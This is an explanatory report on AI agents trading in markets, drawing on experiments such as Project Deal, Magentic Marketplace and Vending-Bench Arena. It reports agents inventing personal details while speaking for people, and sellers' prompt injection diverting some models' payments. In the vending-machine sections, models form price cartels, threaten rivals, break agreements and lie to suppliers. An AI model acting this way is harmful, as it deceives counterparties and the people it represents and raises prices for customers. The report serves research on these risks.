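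Participants also ranked the four bundles of items that their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate preference for Opus could easily have gone undetected in a group this small.

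People could plausibly have overlooked the difference, because a Haiku user lost roughly $13 on prices over five deals and the bundles contained different things. Someone who got the lamp they wanted might reasonably prefer that bundle even if the lamp cost $3 more. Outside an experiment, the disadvantage would be harder to see because a user would have no second set of results for comparison.

### A second snowboard and an imaginary move

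One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had accurately inferred his taste from a short interview but did not know what he owned. He had little use for a second snowboard at any price, and neither the number of deals nor the prices would reveal the mistake. Asking him before the deal would have prevented it. Anthropic, which ran the agents without any human involvement, says they should not be used that way in practice.

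An agent can follow its instructions and still make an odd purchase. Another employee told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls.

Agents can also misrepresent people in conversation. One employee offered a free day with her dog, and her agent discussed the arrangements with a colleague's agent. One of the agents apologised for a late reply, saying life had been busy since moving into a new place, and mentioned a new chair. Claude had made these details up. The researchers suspect that it was playing a person chatting online instead of acting as somebody's agent. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an earlier Claude agent that ran a small office shop also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

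The invented house move did no harm, and the colleague got the day with the dog. But if an agent selling a bicycle invented a recent repair, the buyer might pay too much and blame the owner, who had never made the claim. The higher price would also count as a success in any test that scored only the seller's profit.

### One book each

Project Deal had no independent record of how much each person wanted each item. Anthropic designed the sequel, Project Swap (September 2026), to measure this more directly. Employees in six offices each brought one book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then promoted the books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

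Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's, one pair of books at a time. The agents agreed with their principals on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is much closer to guessing than to full agreement, though the researchers call it surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

By a rough calculation, 61% means that somebody who takes home only the agent's first-ranked book will get about the fourth book on their own list, on average, if the agent's errors behave like random noise. A book picked at random would average between fifth and sixth.

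Agents with such imprecise information can leave people with the wrong books even if they trade perfectly given what they know. Suppose Ana has a thriller and Ben has a biography, and each would prefer the other's book. If Ana's agent has wrongly concluded that she likes thrillers best, it will refuse to swap. Ben then misses out too, although his agent understood him correctly.

This fits the main finding of Project Swap. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants. In the earlier experiments with fictional principals, each agent knew its own side's values exactly, so this kind of loss could not occur. High scores in those experiments therefore don't measure how well an agent learns what a person wants, which may be the harder part of trading for them.

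A longer interview might help, but it would take some of the time people hope to save. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh better decisions against less effort. An agent could also ask its questions later, when a particular book is on offer and the answer would affect a deal.

### Aggressive instructions and asking prices

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly because they would be dealing with colleagues, while others wanted hard bargaining. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The researchers had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive tactics. Their items sold for about $6 more than other people's.

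However, these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, before any bargaining began, so their goods may have been more valuable. Suppose one person asks $20 for a lamp and would accept $10, while another asks $40 for a chair and would accept $30. If both agents settle halfway between these prices, the lamp sells for $15 and the chair for $35, even though neither agent bargained better than the other.

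The researchers therefore measured where each sale price fell between the seller's minimum and asking price. In this example, both prices are halfway. By this measure, the advantage of aggressive sellers shrank to about $1, which chance could explain. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either.

The agents responded to people's instructions about style. At one participant's request, an agent negotiated throughout as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. So the lack of a clear effect on prices does not seem to be due to agents ignoring their instructions.

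### The model against the instructions

In Project Deal, the model seemed to matter much more than the instructions. Project Swap provides better evidence for this. Anthropic replayed every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that people should worry about which model represents them and not about what they tell it.

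Project Deal measured the effect of instructions much less precisely than the effect of the model. Many participants changed models between the four markets, so the researchers could compare the same person's results under both models. Each person's instructions stayed the same, so the researchers could only compare people who gave aggressive instructions with people who didn't. An Opus agent was about 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell an item than a Haiku agent, and an agent with aggressive instructions was 5.2 points more likely to sell than other agents. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the second is far less certain. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more than others, with a margin of error of about $4, so such instructions could still save a buyer as much as Opus did.

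The experiment also varied the models much more than the instructions. It compared the company's best model with its smallest, while the instructions differed mainly in tone. Larger changes in instructions have had large effects in other experiments. In Erlei and Meub's market for expert services, for example, the sellers' stated goal determined whether any buyers entered in a single round of trade. Anthropic notes some tension between its results and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues that reached similar conclusions to its own about the effect of model size.

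An asking price is also an instruction. Adjusting for asking prices is right if aggressive sellers simply had more valuable goods. But if some of them asked for more because they wanted to bargain hard, and this raised the final price, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to reveal. Randomly assigning asking prices to identical goods would distinguish the two cases.

The results from Project Swap also concern negotiating outcomes, but most of the shortfall came from what the agents did not know about the people they represented. A person may gain more from telling their agent that they have already read every thriller in the office than from having a better negotiator, even if the researchers would not count that information as an instruction about bargaining. A stronger model could still help if it asked better questions.

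Both projects used volunteers from one company and only that company's models. Replaying a trading floor dozens of times averages out the randomness in the agents' behaviour, but it does not add people with different tastes, budgets or ways of explaining what they want. A market of Claude agents also cannot show how they would fare against other companies' models. The differences between models in Bergemann and colleagues' price negotiations suggest that the choice of model matters in these markets too.

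Conditions were also unusually friendly. The participants in Project Deal were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, and the company had given them the money to spend. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. An instruction never to sell below a certain price could matter a great deal if somebody tried to trick the agent, even though it makes little difference otherwise.

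Anthropic employees goaded the shop agent from Project Vend into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The company later moved the experiment to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where nearly 70 journalists took part. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which draws on the newspaper's report, they twice persuaded the agent to cut all its prices to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged board minutes suspending the authority of the AI agent that supervised it. The shop agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

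## Finding partners in markets with many agents

Unlike an agent in a two-agent negotiation, an agent on a trading floor like the one in Project Swap has to find possible partners, learn what each one offers, compare the offers and decide when to stop looking. Prices also matter more with many traders, because they should rise when buyers compete for scarce goods and fall when sellers compete for customers.

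### What the first adequate offer costs

Suppose a meal is worth $20 to a customer, and restaurants' prices are equally likely to be anywhere from $5 to $15. Any of these prices leaves the customer better off. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $10 on average. The lowest of three offers averages $7.50, and the lowest of nine averages $6.

Looking further makes sense as long as the expected saving is larger than the cost of another enquiry. If the best price so far is *r*, the next offer is lower with probability (*r* − 5)/10, and then by (*r* − 5)/2 on average, so the expected saving is

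(*r* − 5)² / 20.

If an enquiry costs 20 cents, the saving equals the cost at *r* = 7, so the agent should keep asking until somebody offers $7 or less. On average, this takes five enquiries and costs the customer $7 ($6 for the meal and $1 for the search), compared with $10.20 for taking the first offer. If each enquiry cost $5, the agent should take the first offer. Doing so is a mistake only when further enquiries are cheap, as they usually are for software.

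Most real searches also involve checking whether a product is suitable. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models a customer hiring a caterer, with each firm put through a series of costly pass-or-fail checks. The customer can stop, drop a firm, or switch to another and return to the first one later.

### Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which agents represent both customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. A purchase takes four steps:

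1. The customer's agent writes a search query and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It messages some of them to ask about items, prices and extras.
3. The businesses' agents reply and send order proposals.
4. The customer's agent pays for a proposal.

If a purchase includes everything the customer asked for, the customer gains the value of the order minus its price. Otherwise, they lose the price. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If that average is $10, the order is worth $20, so a suitable meal for $9 brings a gain of $11, but the same meal at a restaurant without the requested parking brings a loss of $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

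The researchers compared the agents with four simple rules:

- choose at random among businesses that sell the right items;
- choose the cheapest of those businesses;
- choose at random among businesses that also have the right extras;
- choose the cheapest business that has everything, which gives the highest possible welfare.

With an ordinary text search, the proprietary models did better than the first two rules. With an ideal search, which gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and some other models came close to the maximum. The agents could therefore question businesses and choose among a few good ones, but they lost value when they had to find the good ones themselves.

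They also did worse when the ordinary search returned more results. The approximate restaurant figures below come mostly from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's summary of the research. The maximum was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
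| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(For GPT-5 with 100 results, Microsoft writes 1,400 in the text, but the company's chart and the 44% fall in the paper both imply about 1,100.)

According to the paper's abstract, models approach the best outcome only with ideal search. But GPT-5 reached 2,000 with three ordinary search results, which suggests that a short list may be enough. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this experiment, so its drop with 100 results may be a poor guide to how it would perform with more reasoning.

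A longer list of results can hurt an agent, even though a skilled one could ignore most of them. Given 100 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses, sending over a hundred messages per customer, but did worse than with three results. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations fill the model's context with irrelevant material and make an unsuitable business more likely to send the first proposal.

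### Speed against quality

The order of proposals mattered because agents usually accepted the first one they received. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o chose the first of three proposals every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% of the time. The lowest rate in either market was 60%, for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. Bansal and colleagues conclude that speed matters more than quality, and that a business that responds quickly has a 10- to 30-fold advantage over one that responds late.

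The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is weaker. The researchers tested the effect of list order with three identical businesses, and they describe no differences in price or quality between the proposals either. If the proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing by choosing the first. The ratio then shows that speed decides between equally good proposals, but not how much quality it can outweigh. The ratio also varies. With contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time, only 4.5 times its rate for third proposals. The restaurant percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 purchases.

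Even so, the agents were making a mistake. They were told to find the lowest price that met every requirement, and an agent that pays before the other proposals arrive can't know whether they are better. A stronger test would make the second proposal $3 cheaper and measure how many customers still pay the first business.

Newer studies test for a related bias towards the first option in a list. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, with all the options visible at once. Five small or older models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it cost. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features, though some still leaned towards one position. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found a strong bias towards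 the first option in AI shopping agents. Neither study varied when the offers arrived, so they don't show whether current models still pay the first business to answer.

Agents that stop searching too early in a market may be failing to connect the decision to stop with the value of what they have, rather than being hasty. The same failure could explain why agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) searched for too long. Many of them kept searching a knowledge base after judging the results useless. Telling the agents that they could answer without evidence made Qwen3-8B stop sooner, but when it stopped did not depend on what it had found.

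### Sellers who write for agents

A customer's agent also has to judge whether to trust what businesses say. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add false claims to their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews and warnings about competitors. Other businesses inserted text written to look like instructions to the customer's agent, a technique called prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by businesses' attempts to manipulate it. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection, and the small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was vulnerable to the stronger kind of prompt injection in the restaurant market.

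Sellers' agents may adopt milder forms of persuasion without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents running on newer models sold software tools to other agents in 20 markets. They rewrote their product descriptions in between 77% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 100% (Grok 4.6) of turns. The market rejected 1,635 of Claude Opus 5's submissions for being too long, an average of more than two per turn. Rewriting a description can make it more informative, so these counts don't measure deception.

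*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures a marketing message by the price increase it can offset. If an agent is equally likely to buy a plain kettle at $30 or one labelled "bestseller" at $33, the label is worth $3 to the seller. This lets researchers compare the effect of persuasion with the cost of a poor search.

### One seller and several buyers

A seller with several interested buyers faces a similar problem, because it doesn't know who would pay the most. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a seller negotiate the sale of one item with three buyers in separate private conversations. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any buyer, so it could not send all three to everyone.

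One buyer's budget was 40% to 55% of the item's public list price, another's was 65% to 80%, and the third's was 100% to 115%. All three had to open at 25% to 30% of the list price, so their first bids gave almost nothing away. The seller's score was

(sale price − cost) / (list price − cost),

with a maximum of 1. No sale scored 0, and offering or accepting a price below cost scored −1.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, using this score as the reward. They compared it with 12 other sellers, including its untrained version, on 128 new products. The last column below gives the scores in a second market with different rules.

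| Seller | Score | Share of surplus per deal | Deal rate | Deals with the richest buyer | Score in second market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.58 | 70% | 83% | 99.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.12 | 18% | 68% | 38% | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 0.08 | 13% | 64% | 48% | 0.30 |
| Untrained Qwen3 | −0.15 | 5% | 36% | 57% | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues say the scores are low because general-purpose models fix on the best bid they have and don't explore. In one case, the seller had a stroller bag with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99. The untrained model wrote only to the buyer with the highest opening bid and sold the bag for $19, though another buyer could have paid $40.11. With the same bag but different buyer budgets, the trained model asked all three buyers for the full list price. One raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the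 model accepted.

GPT-5.1 contacted an average of 2.94 of the three buyers, more than any other model, but sold to the richest one only slightly more often than if it had chosen at random. Lack of exploration therefore doesn't explain its result; the model apparently settled for too little.

### Skill or a better script

Training corrected one clear error, which was going below cost. The Qwen3 seller trained with the penalty of −1 never did so in either market, unlike the smaller model that Bergemann and colleagues trained without such a penalty.

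Its success in finding the richest buyer is harder to interpret. In the first market, that buyer was always the only one who could pay the list price. For the stroller bag, a buyer with a budget of 80% of the list price could pay at most $27.99. A seller that insists on $30 will therefore sell to the richest buyer or to nobody, without having to identify the richest buyer. During training, the model's prices and its share of deals with the richest buyer rose together, as one would expect if it had mainly learned to hold out for a high price.

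A short script might do much the same by asking everyone for the list price, returning to whoever raises their bid, and accepting the best bid before the messages run out. The 12 comparisons did not include a fixed rule like this, so nobody knows how much of the 0.58 it would earn.

The second market provides a partial test. It had five buyers and nine messages, buyers chose their own opening bids, and each budget was equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 115% of the list price. Each buyer had a 20% chance of being able to pay the list price, so in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of these markets nobody could. A skilled seller would lower the price when no bid came close to the list price.

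The trained model's deal rate fell to 71%, while GPT-5.1's rose to 95%. The trained model probably held out too often for prices near the list price, as its training had rewarded. Liu and colleagues call its behaviour "strategic selectivity", but the seller has only one item and no later customers, so it earns nothing if it fails to sell. GPT-5.1's deal rate also shows that almost every market had a buyer who would pay more than the cost.

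The trained model still had the highest score because it took 77% of the surplus per deal, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1. It also responded to buyers' bids. The richest buyer made the highest opening bid in 64% of these markets, and the trained model sold to the richest buyer in 71% of its deals. However, GPT-5.1 without reasoning did so in 69% of its deals while contacting just over one buyer on average, so most of this accuracy could come from following the highest opening bid.

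The trained policy therefore seems to follow a good script with some adaptation. It responds to which buyer is raising its bid, but less to whether any buyer can pay its target price. The buyers in the second market were also versions of one model from a single training run, so the test provides little evidence about very different opponents. A more informative test would set the highest budget at 90% of the list price and add the short script as a baseline.

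### A town where prices hardly move

In these experiments, the researchers controlled demand and the agents traded one order at a time. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) places 100 agents in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. The agents work shifts, buy food and talk to one another, and those who own businesses can change prices and wages. The program accounts for every rupee, so the researchers could trace where the money went.

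They compared two-week runs with few tourists and runs with 12 times as many, all using the model Qwen3.8-27B.

| | 0.5 tourists per hour | 6 tourists per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, in rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid, in rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
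| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Revenue rose because more businesses traded and each one earned more. Wages barely changed, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. In a typical run, agents changed a price about 18 times in some 28,000 actions.

Keeping prices fixed can be expensive. Suppose a café can serve 40 meals a day and 100 tourists want one at 300 rupees. If every extra 5 rupees puts off one tourist, the café could charge 600 and still sell all 40 meals, doubling its revenue. But a café with empty tables has less reason to raise its prices, and an owner who can easily find staff has little reason to raise wages. So we can't conclude from the totals alone that the owners made bad decisions.

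Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices were sticky partly by design and that they did not separate the effect of the design from the agents' reluctance to change prices. They also did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change the result. They planned 30 runs per condition but carried out nine, all in one town.

In another experiment, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later the agents still held 96.7% of the money, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The comparison is a little unfair, because the only purchase among the economic actions the researchers list is food.

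The agents' attempts to meet one another are clearer evidence of scripted behaviour. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the program limited how many conversations an agent could have at once. The agents received an error message that plainly explained the limit thousands of times, but they didn't send invitations noticeably less often.

When the researchers replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23%, and each outcome they measured moved in the same direction in all nine matched pairs of runs. Economic actions also failed more than twice as often with gpt-oss-20b, so some of the difference may come from errors in using the program rather than different economic choices. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, though with only six pairs of runs the researchers could have missed a moderate one.

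Two weeks may also be too short to judge an economy. The correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.96 after two weeks but 0.75 in the only 26-week run.

### Two ways for a market to fail

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) built two markets in which the agents' choices can ruin the whole market. In the first, five firms sell the same good to simple simulated consumers for 365 days. Each unit costs a firm 1. Each consumer sees one, three or five prices and buys at the lowest of them. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

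When consumers saw three prices, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, but none run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The surviving Gemini and GPT firms then charged more than three times the unit cost. Each percentage is based on only 15 firms, five in each of three runs.

The researchers then told some firms to keep their price above cost whatever their competitors did. With all five firms following this scripted rule, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7%. But when consumers could see all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five had the instruction.

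Karten and colleagues attribute the failures to firms undercutting one another until they sell below cost, but some of the bankruptcies reflect the market's design rather than poor pricing. Every day a firm pays 2 in overheads and a 5% tax on its cash, so one that starts with 500 and sells nothing is bankrupt after 51 days. If the five firms share about 30 sales a day equally, each must charge at least 1.33 to cover its overheads, so firms can fail without ever selling below the unit cost of 1. When consumers see every price, a firm that charges slightly more than the cheapest firm sells nothing until the cheapest firm runs out of stock.

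The second market has 12 buyers and 12 sellers of used cars. One dishonest agent controls up to nine of the sellers, advertises poor cars as good ones, and replaces any identity whose reputation falls too low. The fake sellers received less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them and 10% to 17% when there were nine. Buyers also made fewer bids when there were nine.

Those shares are small given that three-quarters of the sellers are fake, but each mistake is expensive. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a poor car, worth $5,000, loses $40,000. Buying five excellent cars, worth $50,000 each, at the lowest normal price of $42,500 gains only $37,500. When there were six fake sellers, a prompt that told buyers to compare prices, descriptions and reputations cut the fake sellers' share by about 30%.

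The researchers gave each of 20 models a single score from 0 to 1 that combined stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit. Hermes 3, an open model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.72, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.60) and GPT-5.4 (0.38). Hermes 4, which is the same size as Hermes 3, scored 0.18, and the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 0.57. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.47 to 0.79 after reinforcement learning in the two markets.

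Karten and colleagues conclude that the ability to avoid such market failures is separate from general ability. Most of their evidence concerns model size, which is a poor measure of ability across model generations. The low scores of the two frontier models support the conclusion better, but the exact ranking is uncertain because each setting was run only three times. Each part of the score is relative to the best model in the comparison, so adding a model can change all the scores. The trained model leads partly because it practised in the markets used for the test.

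The score also leaves out what consumers pay in the first market, where "welfare" means that firms survive. Five firms that all held their prices at three times the unit cost would score well on stability, survival and profit.

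## Competing sellers, price wars and price agreements

The firms in Karten and colleagues' market ruined one another by cutting prices. Sellers can escape a price war by agreeing to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, language-model sellers were able to make such agreements, and many did.

### Agreement, coordination and coincidence

Suppose three vending machines all charge $2.15 for a drink. Their operators may have an explicit agreement, meaning they told one another what they would charge. (Rivals can also agree to divide up products or customers.) Even without talking, each operator may keep its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. Economists call this tacit coordination. Or the operators may pay the same wholesale price and add the same markup without considering one another, which is called parallel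 pricing.

Competition law generally bans explicit agreements between rivals but does not treat tacit coordination as an offence in itself. Researchers can usually identify an agreement from the sellers' messages. To tell tacit coordination from parallel pricing, they have to intervene, for example by forcing one machine's price down to $1.90 for a few days. Operators who coordinate tacitly should respond by cutting their prices, then return to $2.15 when that machine does, much as a Gemini agent did with its quantities in the Cournot game. Operators who follow a fixed markup should not react.

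The price level matters too, because sellers with equal costs who compete hard also charge identical prices, but close to cost.

### The temptation to undercut

Suppose each of the three operators pays $1.50 per drink. Every day, 90 buyers each buy one drink from the cheapest machine, splitting equally among machines that tie for the lowest price. If all three operators charge $2.15, each sells 30 drinks and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. If one lowers its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 drinks and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, while the others earn nothing.

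The cost of undercutting depends on what the others do next. Suppose they start a price war that reduces everybody's profit to zero for good. Let δ be the weight that an operator puts on a dollar earned tomorrow compared with a dollar earned today. Keeping the agreement is then worth

19.50 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 19.50 / (1 − δ),

and undercutting is worth $57.60 once. Keeping the agreement pays only if δ is at least 1 − 19.50/57.60, or about 0.66.

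An agreement is harder to keep with more sellers, because a seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all the market's profit, while one that keeps to the agreement gets only its share. With *n* sellers, the threshold is about 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.88 for eight and 0.95 for twenty.

When prices change daily, 0.66 is easy to reach. An operator that cares only about its bank balance at the end of the year gives every day the same weight, so it should undercut only in the last two days, when it has less than $57.60 of agreed profit left to lose. But if all sellers expect a price war in those two days, they have no future profits to protect on the day before, so they should undercut then too. By the same reasoning, the agreement fails on every earlier day, back to the first, though sellers may not reason that far ahead.

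Weak retaliation also fails to deter undercutting. If the other two operators only match the price of $2.14 the next day, all three earn $19.20 a day from then on. The undercutter gains an extra $38.10 on the first day and loses 30 cents on each later day, so its losses take 127 days to cancel the gain.

### Vending machines side by side

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, has language models run simulated vending machines. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), each model worked alone. Even the best models had runs in which they forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and they rarely recovered. In the current solo version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and is scored by its bank balance after a simulated year. It is prompted to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September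 2026 with an average of $15,515. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location for the year. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a small price cut can win most of the sales, as in the calculation above.

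Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena in February 2026. Futurism reported that the model averaged just over $8,000 across five solo runs, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. Andon Labs also observed two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, forming price cartels. The three models' other tactics included lying about paying refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

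In the best-known run, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy tourist street in a simulated San Francisco. The models knew that their competitors were AI models, but all used human pseudonyms, so they couldn't tell which was which. They could also write to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act on a report but never acted on any.

All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes what followed. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report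 it because it considered Sol's move competitive, not fraudulent. Opus then matched the $2.14 price, and Sol, which had broken the agreement first, asked management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking it.

In the calculation above, undercutting is profitable when the other seller responds weakly, by only matching the lower price. Opus would have done better to cut its price much further for a few days, or to refuse an agreement that nobody could enforce. Undercutting was in Sol's financial interest if Sol predicted that Opus would respond weakly, but the published account doesn't show whether it did.

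Sol finished the round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed. The $400 between the first two is too small to show that betrayal paid. In the solo test, where luck with rivals plays no part, the margins on these two models' average balances are $1,338 and $2,094. (The $11,182 that some news reports give as Opus 5's result in the competition is its solo average.)

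### From cartels to refusals

One dramatic run says little about how often models collude. Andon Labs' counts over several games are more useful, although the numbers are small.

| Sellers | Arena games | Price agreements | Final balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 (June) | 5 | Fable 5 started all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did | Fable 5 finished last |
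| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 (July) | 6 for Opus 5 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all 6 | About $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 (September) | 4 | None | $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 |

The June figures come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Because five games is a small sample, the company also ran 24 games in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 games and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still arise about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as large, so the number of emails can't be the whole explanation.

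Opus 4.8 could be a committed cartel member. In one run, it agreed to a price-fixing proposal and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against sellers who charged less than the agreed price, pointing out that it and its partner had larger cash reserves. Such threats matter because a price agreement lasts only if undercutting it is expensive.

The September results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), look like a reversal of the behavior of Opus 5, which colluded in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the two models faced different competitors, and collusion requires at least two willing sellers. Pairing Opus 5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 would show whether it also refuses when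 a rival keeps proposing agreements.

The new models refused to collude, but Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This standard is stricter than the honesty ratings in the grocery experiment, where another model judged each conversation.

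The balances offer no sign that collusion made sellers richer. Every model with both scores earned less in the Arena than alone.

| Model | Solo average | Arena balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

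Opus 5 lost more to competition than any other model, including those that never colluded, which suggests that cartels did not protect profits well. The comparison is rough because the competitors differed. Still, the result makes sense if cartel members often cheat, because a seller that honours an agreement sells nothing when others break it. A seller outside a cartel can also profit from it by charging slightly less than its members. GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel in the June games and still finished ahead of Fable 5.

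### Matching prices to the penny

The Arena's sellers could write to one another, but sellers may be able to keep prices high without communicating. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* studies simple learning programs that set prices, which competition regulators were already worried about. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer examined the same concern with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their GPT-4 agents could not exchange messages, yet they soon charged more than the competitive price. This paper is also the source of the experiment described earlier, in which one of two profit-seeking prompts led to much higher prices. It found that the agents' concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. These results suggest tacit coordination, but GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may behave differently.

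Anthropic ran a newer version of this test for its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems. Three to eight agents sold the same good, whose wholesale price was 10, and each sought to maximise its own profit. They played a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest seller. In the standard one-round form, sellers with equal costs undercut one another until the price roughly equals their cost.

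When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would sell in which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Anthropic doesn't identify the models or report the number of runs, so the experiment shows that such agreements can form quickly but not how often they do.

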